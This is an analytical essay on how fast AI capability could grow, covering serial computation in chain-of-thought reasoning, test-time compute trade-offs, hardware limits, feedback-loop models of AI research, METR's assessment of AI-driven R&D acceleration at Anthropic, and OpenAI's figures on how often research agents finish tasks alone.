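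Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, obtained a tighter limit by assuming that the model rounds every number to a fixed precision, as real computers do. Without written working, such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of ones, but with T steps of working it can imitate any logic circuit with T gates. At each step, the model looks up the inputs to one gate, calculates its output and writes it down for later steps to use. The proof allows different weights for each input length, so it doesn't show that one model can handle every length.

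Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on four tasks. In one, the model had to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. When it couldn't write out intermediate steps, its accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing among five answers. When it could, even shallow models solved the task. The worked examples also gave the models more information during training, so they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read back their own predictions. Those models did worse, which suggests that being able to use earlier results also helped. Writing out steps brought the largest gains on the three tasks that researchers believe to be inherently serial. The fourth task, adding a list of numbers and finding the remainder after division by seven, has a parallel solution, and shallow models could do it without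 intermediate steps if the list was not too long.

An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Jason Wei and colleagues asked language models to write a row of dots, as long as their usual written reasoning, before answering. The models did no better than when they answered directly. Writing the dots took just as many passes through the model as writing the reasoning, but the dots carried no results from one pass to the next.

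An LSTM passes its results from each token to the next, so its depth grows with the length of the text. Transformers don't, which lets developers train them on all the tokens at once. That change made transformers so successful, but it also reduced their serial depth. Asking a model to think "step by step" restores some of that depth, which may explain why the phrase helps so much. Reasoning training then taught models to use much longer chains of reasoning.

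### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They criticise researchers for reporting compute as a single number, which doesn't distinguish between the two. The compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness. On an inherently serial problem, a small change that lets a shallow model use its earlier results may help far more than multiplying the operations it performs in parallel.

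In one example, a network with eight layers of 256 units learned to control a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly 128 times as many weights between its layers. This is a striking result for depth, but it concerns only small networks and one kind of task.

A model that runs for many steps does not necessarily do much serial computation. A diffusion model, which many image generators use, starts with random noise and cleans it up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that such a model can't solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited rounds, if the network that removes the noise has a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the problem. The result fits the finding that image quality usually stops improving after a few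 hundred rounds, and that further training can cut this to one to four rounds with little loss of quality.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt at a problem or on many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a task on which the long attempt has an enormous advantage. The model gets a scrambled list of connections that form two separate mazes, and must find which of two exits is connected to the start. Each maze has a series of junctions where a short path, a long path and a dead end all look the same from the entrance.

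The researchers trained some small transformers to write only the shortest route and others to write out a complete search, including the wrong turns. A model that can't see ahead has a one-in-three chance of choosing the short path at the first junction and a one-in-four chance at each later one, where it might also turn back. For a maze of depth d, its chance of finding the shortest route is:

1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d − 1))

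At depth five, each attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so a model would need about 530 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Each additional level quadruples the number of attempts needed. In the experiment, the shortest-route model found a valid path at depth five 0% of the time, while the model trained to search always succeeded. Three language models with about 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern on another version of the maze. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and with fewer tokens, even many attempts helped little.

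Training can also lengthen the chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on maze paths without wrong turns, then repeatedly trained it on its own successful answers. After four rounds, its success rate on mazes of depth three had risen from 21% to 92%, and its answers had grown longer. It had also begun to backtrack, which none of its original training examples showed.

Results on ordinary tests are less one-sided. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on four sets of mathematics problems in which longer chains beat a majority vote among shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that repeatedly refining an answer gave an advantage across several families of open models. On the addition task of Sinha and colleagues, majority voting did much worse than writing out the working, even when it used as many tokens.

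Other studies found the opposite. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than telling a model to keep thinking, and about 47% more accurate than forcing it to think for an exact length. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several answers to the same question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest.

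These findings are compatible because a longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more useful steps. A model may write a long answer because it is stuck, so the longest of several attempts is often less likely to be correct. A model made to continue after it has finished may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A problem needs a certain number of steps, and parallel attempts can't make up for having too few, but steps beyond that number may add only mistakes. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once the chain was long enough, more parallel attempts could be a better use of compute than lengthening it further.

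Parallel attempts also have limits. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand tries for each success, and when no program can check the answers, the model also has to recognise the right one. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easier problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more compute.

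*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison that includes the price of every attempt, judgment and revision. It tested five inexpensive reasoning models on mathematics, programming and computer tasks, and compared them with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. One attempt at a mathematics or programming problem could already use up to 131,072 tokens, so methods such as revising an answer or choosing among several came on top of long reasoning. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% in one attempt, 80.0% when it criticised and revised its answer, and 86.7% when it chose among three attempts. Opus scored 95.0% and cost $0.103 per problem, compared with $0.176 for the three attempts.

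In programming, choosing between two attempts by running them on a few example tests produced 31 more correct answers across the five models and lost none. Letting the model itself choose among three attempts did more harm than good, mainly because it sometimes failed to submit any of them. On tasks that used apps, where a program cannot undo its actions, regular self-review lowered DeepSeek's score from 48.7% to 34.4%, while Opus scored 92.5%. DeepSeek beat Opus in programming, 99% to 93%, but it did so with a single attempt. Outside programming, using a better model helped more than giving a weaker one additional attempts, as Yudkowsky's ranking would suggest.

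### Waiting for the rest of the world

Thinking is only part of most work. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that processors can't share limits how much extra processors can help. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a fraction f of the time goes into thinking, and a new chip speeds up the thinking s times, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

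1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 11 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.5 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes up half of research time, making it a thousand times faster only doubles the pace of research, and making it eleven times faster already achieves most of that gain. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, the thousandfold speedup makes research about ten times as fast.

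Faster thinking would speed up research much more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky thinks that doubling astronomers' thinking speed would mostly frustrate them, because every minute on their best telescopes is already scheduled. Pure mathematics is close to the other extreme. Yudkowsky also observes that most laboratories shut down at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that researchers limit progress there more than equipment does. That is a reasonable inference for work that people control step by step, but many experiments, such as growing cells or testing a drug, continue overnight without anyone having to think about them.

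Software engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to help find a fault in a graphics driver. The fix was one line, but finding it took 24 test versions of the code and 18 restarts. If each restart and test took five minutes, all 18 would have taken an hour and a half even with an AI that thought instantly.

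Amdahl's formula assumes that researchers keep working the same way. Yudkowsky argues that fast thinkers would reorganise their work around the delay. They could plan each experiment more carefully, get more out of existing data and put more effort into building faster instruments. He compares a fast AI to a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. He concedes that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting software, so waiting could still slow a very fast AI, especially at first.

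Yudkowsky also suggested in 2013 that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, tiny molecular machines might follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020. Biologists now use it widely, but six years later nobody has built the general-purpose molecular factories he had in mind. This doesn't refute him, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and he was describing a superintelligence. It does show that years of physical work can remain after the thinking part of a problem is suddenly solved.

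### The argument that brains are nearly efficient

Yudkowsky expects machines to far exceed the brain, partly because he considers the brain inefficient. He puts its energy use at about half a million times the theoretical minimum. Jacob Cannell, who has worked on graphics programming and neural networks, disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He argues that brains are near a Pareto frontier, where improving one important quality, such as energy use, requires giving up some of another, such as size or reliability.

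Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on about 10 watts. That is 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold saving would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 30 times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at body temperature. Cannell considers this too little, because each operation handles more than one bit and has to work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less energy, but he expects them to be much larger, slower or more prone to error.

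Even if Cannell is right about energy, the limit is less restrictive than it sounds. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains, so its owner can accept much lower efficiency. A Pareto frontier also allows trade-offs. Brains evolved with little energy to spare, which favoured slow neurons, but an engineer with plenty of electricity can choose speed. Cannell himself thinks machines built from cell-like parts would trade speed for energy efficiency and could take years or decades to train.

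Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about serial computation. Yudkowsky thinks a skilled designer with a billion serial steps per second could match human intelligence using fewer total operations than the brain. Cannell replies that a large chip has nearly 100 billion transistors, and that running one instruction at a time leaves almost all of them idle. The best AI systems therefore run on highly parallel chips. Results from later models partly support both views. Reasoning models improved a great deal with longer chains of reasoning, but each step is still an enormous parallel computation.

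Chess gives some support to the view that the brain is inefficient. Kasparov considered only a few positions a second and could still compete with Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million. But by 2013 a program called Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Kasparov using 2.8 billion operations a second, a tiny fraction of Cannell's estimate for the brain. Cannell argues that games like chess and Go are so simple that most of a large brain is wasted on them. This is a good reason not to expect the same saving in computation for general intelligence, but it doesn't settle how much a better algorithm could save on ordinary problems, and neither does a calculation about energy.

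Physics limits speed in other ways. Light travels about five centimetres during one cycle of a six-gigahertz processor, so the parts of a large computer can't all exchange results on every cycle. Higher clock rates also produce much more heat, which is the main reason clock rates stopped rising quickly. Because new chips take a long time to make, Cannell expects any sudden jump to rely on better software or on chips that already exist. A better chip design could bring a large gain, but the gain would spread only as fast as factories could make the chips.

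### Fast chips in 2026

Moving data often causes the delay in running a large language model. To produce each token, the chip has to read weights from memory. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of weights for each token and a chip reads 8 terabytes a second, that chip can produce at most 80 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. A company can divide the weights among several chips, but then the chips have to wait for one another. Cerebras, an American chip company, instead makes processors the size of a dinner plate, which hold large amounts of fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

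In August 2026 Cerebras and OpenAI introduced a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers. It produces up to 750 tokens a second, as Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. That is about 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as the quick mode of Claude Opus 4.8. These comparisons involve different models, so they don't measure the chip's contribution alone. Nakamura reports Cerebras's claim that its newer CS-4 system runs the smaller model GPT-OSS-120B at more than 4,400 tokens a second for each user.

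These figures measure speed for one user, which a company can increase without making each operation any cheaper. They therefore don't show an elevenfold gain in compute per dollar, which would equal almost six years of progress at 1.5-fold a year. Er presents the fast version as the same model with no loss of quality, so there is no reason to expect it to solve a problem that the ordinary version couldn't solve with more time.

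With a deadline, a faster model can achieve more than a slower one. In ten minutes, a model that writes 750 tokens a second can produce 450,000 tokens of reasoning, while one that is 11 times slower can produce about 41,000. If a problem needs 100,000, only the fast model will finish in time. This could matter in defending a network during an attack, or in any contest between AI systems, provided the model can use the extra steps well. Without a deadline, faster hardware only shortens the wait. A model that needed a week of uninterrupted reasoning to find a proof would find the same proof in about 15 hours if it ran 11 times faster.

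## When one gain helps produce the next

A model that finds proofs can also help its developers find better training methods. If those methods lead to a better model, and that model helps find further methods, a modest first gain can have a large total effect even though no single step is large.

Let each gain lead to k times as much further gain. A first gain of g then brings kg, which brings k²g, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is:

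g + kg + k²g + … = g ÷ (1 − k)

| k | Total, as a multiple of the first gain | Rounds until half the total has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 1 or more | No limit in the model | |

Gains in efficiency multiply, so g is best measured in logarithms. A method that makes training 10% more efficient would eventually lead, in steps no larger than 10%, to a 2.6-fold improvement at k = 0.9 (1.1¹⁰) and a nearly 14,000-fold one at k = 0.99 (1.1¹⁰⁰).

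The loop multiplies every gain that enters it, so a 14,000-fold improvement that started with one clever method could have started with any other 10% gain. Changes to k itself are more powerful, since raising k from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total effect of every gain.

### The first reactor

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold at k = 1 with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. On 2 December 1942 the team pulled a control rod out of the reactor in stages. After each of the early pulls, the neutron count rose and levelled off, as it does when k is below 1. Then they pulled the rod out another foot, and the count kept rising. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Fermi stopped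 it after four and a half minutes, at about half a watt. Another hour of growth at that rate would in theory have raised the power to about 500 megawatts, the output of a power station.

The last foot had such a large effect only because the earlier pulls had already brought k close to 1. If AI research ever crosses a similar threshold, the change that takes it across may be just as ordinary.

The reactor also shows that speed depends on how long each round of splitting takes, as well as on k. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006). A round took about a tenth of a second on average, because roughly 0.65% of the neutrons emerge seconds after the split. If all of them had emerged at once, a round would have taken about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction rate would have doubled in little more than a second at the same k.

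Fermi's reactor used up almost none of its uranium, so k barely changed while the reaction grew. AI research differs because researchers use up the easy improvements first, which lowers k. Suppose k starts at 1.2, well above the threshold, and falls by 10% after each round. The gains grow for two rounds and then shrink, and their total is only about eight times the first gain, less than a constant k of 0.9 would produce. But k can also rise if better AI systems take over a larger share of the research.

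### Returns to AI research

The best-known attempt to estimate the strength of this loop is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It examines whether progress would keep speeding up if AI systems could do all the work of AI research but the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software further. But each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

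The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the research workforce grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. The time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, is then:

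| Returns, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months |

As with k, the dividing line is 1, but when r is below 1, progress slows without ever stopping. To estimate r, Forethought compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. It concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. In a follow-up later in 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The table shows that this range rules out little.

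Much of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency improved in the past. The 2025 study used a doubling time of about six months, between an estimate of eight months for training language models and one of about four for running them. Estimates in other fields ranged from 25 days, for a program that played the video game Dota, to 16 months, for image recognition. At the 2.1-fold yearly rate that Gundlach's team found, efficiency doubles about every eleven months. An r of 1.2 based on six-month doublings would then fall to about 0.64, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Some past gains also grew with the amount of compute, so they might not continue with a fixed number of chips. But estimates of past progress could also be too low, because measures of efficiency miss entirely new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more.

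The study examines two obstacles. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same supply of chips. Training a new model can also take months, however quickly researchers think of improvements. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, for example, a developer could halve the length of the next training run and still double its effective compute. This argument works for training runs as long as the gains keep coming, but it is less convincing for experiments, since the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale.

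Forethought says its argument requires only ordinary improvements that each help produce the next, not discontinuous jumps.

### The length of a round

In August 2026 Forethought published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which argues that models of this kind make the most extreme outcome look too easy. They usually let capability, A, grow at a rate of:

c × A^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, so the model must have stopped being accurate by then. The formula leaves out an intermediate case, in which the rate is A × log A and A grows faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries.

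The larger omission is the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If each round takes three months, only eight fit into two years, so the total gain over that time is finite however much each round adds. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …), and even a fixed gain per round adds up to infinity. Real rounds can't keep getting shorter forever. If none can take less than a week, the first four take about 24 weeks in total, and after that there are 52 a year, which could still mean extremely fast growth. According to the essay, any period of faster-than-exponential growth should end at about the point where the rounds stop getting shorter.

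The essay also points out that when A measures efficiency, these equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It treats such models as a lower bound because automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until recently, this idea was almost entirely theoretical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether the loop has begun to work inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

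METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

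On those figures, AI's help produced about 38% of Anthropic's current progress (0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 1.9). This share is not an estimate of k, because it doesn't measure how much further gain last year's improvements produced. The help comes from models whose ability comes from years of earlier research and much larger computers.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

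The company's public account had been more cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

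### How much help a doubling takes

Making progress twice as fast requires far more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a simple model where labour and compute for experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to:

√(labour × compute for experiments)

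With the same compute, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra thinks software progress must speed up two- to threefold for overall progress to double, because growth in training compute contributes the rest. That implies four to nine times the labour, which she raises to about ten times because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold.

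That agreement is weak support, because people are bad at judging such speedups. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at estimating the benefit. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress, which makes the feedback loop much weaker.

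She also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But the public figure is an average for one year, so it is consistent with either a pace that is still rising or one that rose once and has since been steady.

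### A faster climb that can look like a jump

A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. That is a large acceleration, but far short of the ten years that would make a rare discontinuity. We also can't tell from this how big the individual improvements were, because one method that doubled efficiency would have had about the same effect on the index as seventy that each added 1%. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might help distinguish these cases, but Anthropic redacted them.

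Outsiders can easily mistake such a climb for a jump, because they see only the models a company releases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this in Anthropic's data. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) When the chart includes unreleased models, the whole line is steeper, and the points don't fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with an unchanged pace otherwise. One could argue for that reading from the public models alone. The faster the loop runs inside a company, the more progress will separate one public model from the next, even if every internal step is small.

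### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), first published in September, measured something closer to the individual parts of research. An AI classifier reviewed work that researchers had given to coding agents, estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The published success rates excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Over six months, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

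A second report in November counted tasks that agents completed with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved quickly, but they still could not finish most of the tasks alone. If a project required five consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and success on each were independent, an agent would complete the project unaided about 2% of the time. The figures also come from OpenAI's private records, so outsiders cannot repeat the classification or see how much the tasks contributed to a better model.

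Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI expected this unevenness to matter more as automation spreads, because the tasks agents do worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 working days for every day of human work, while people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.
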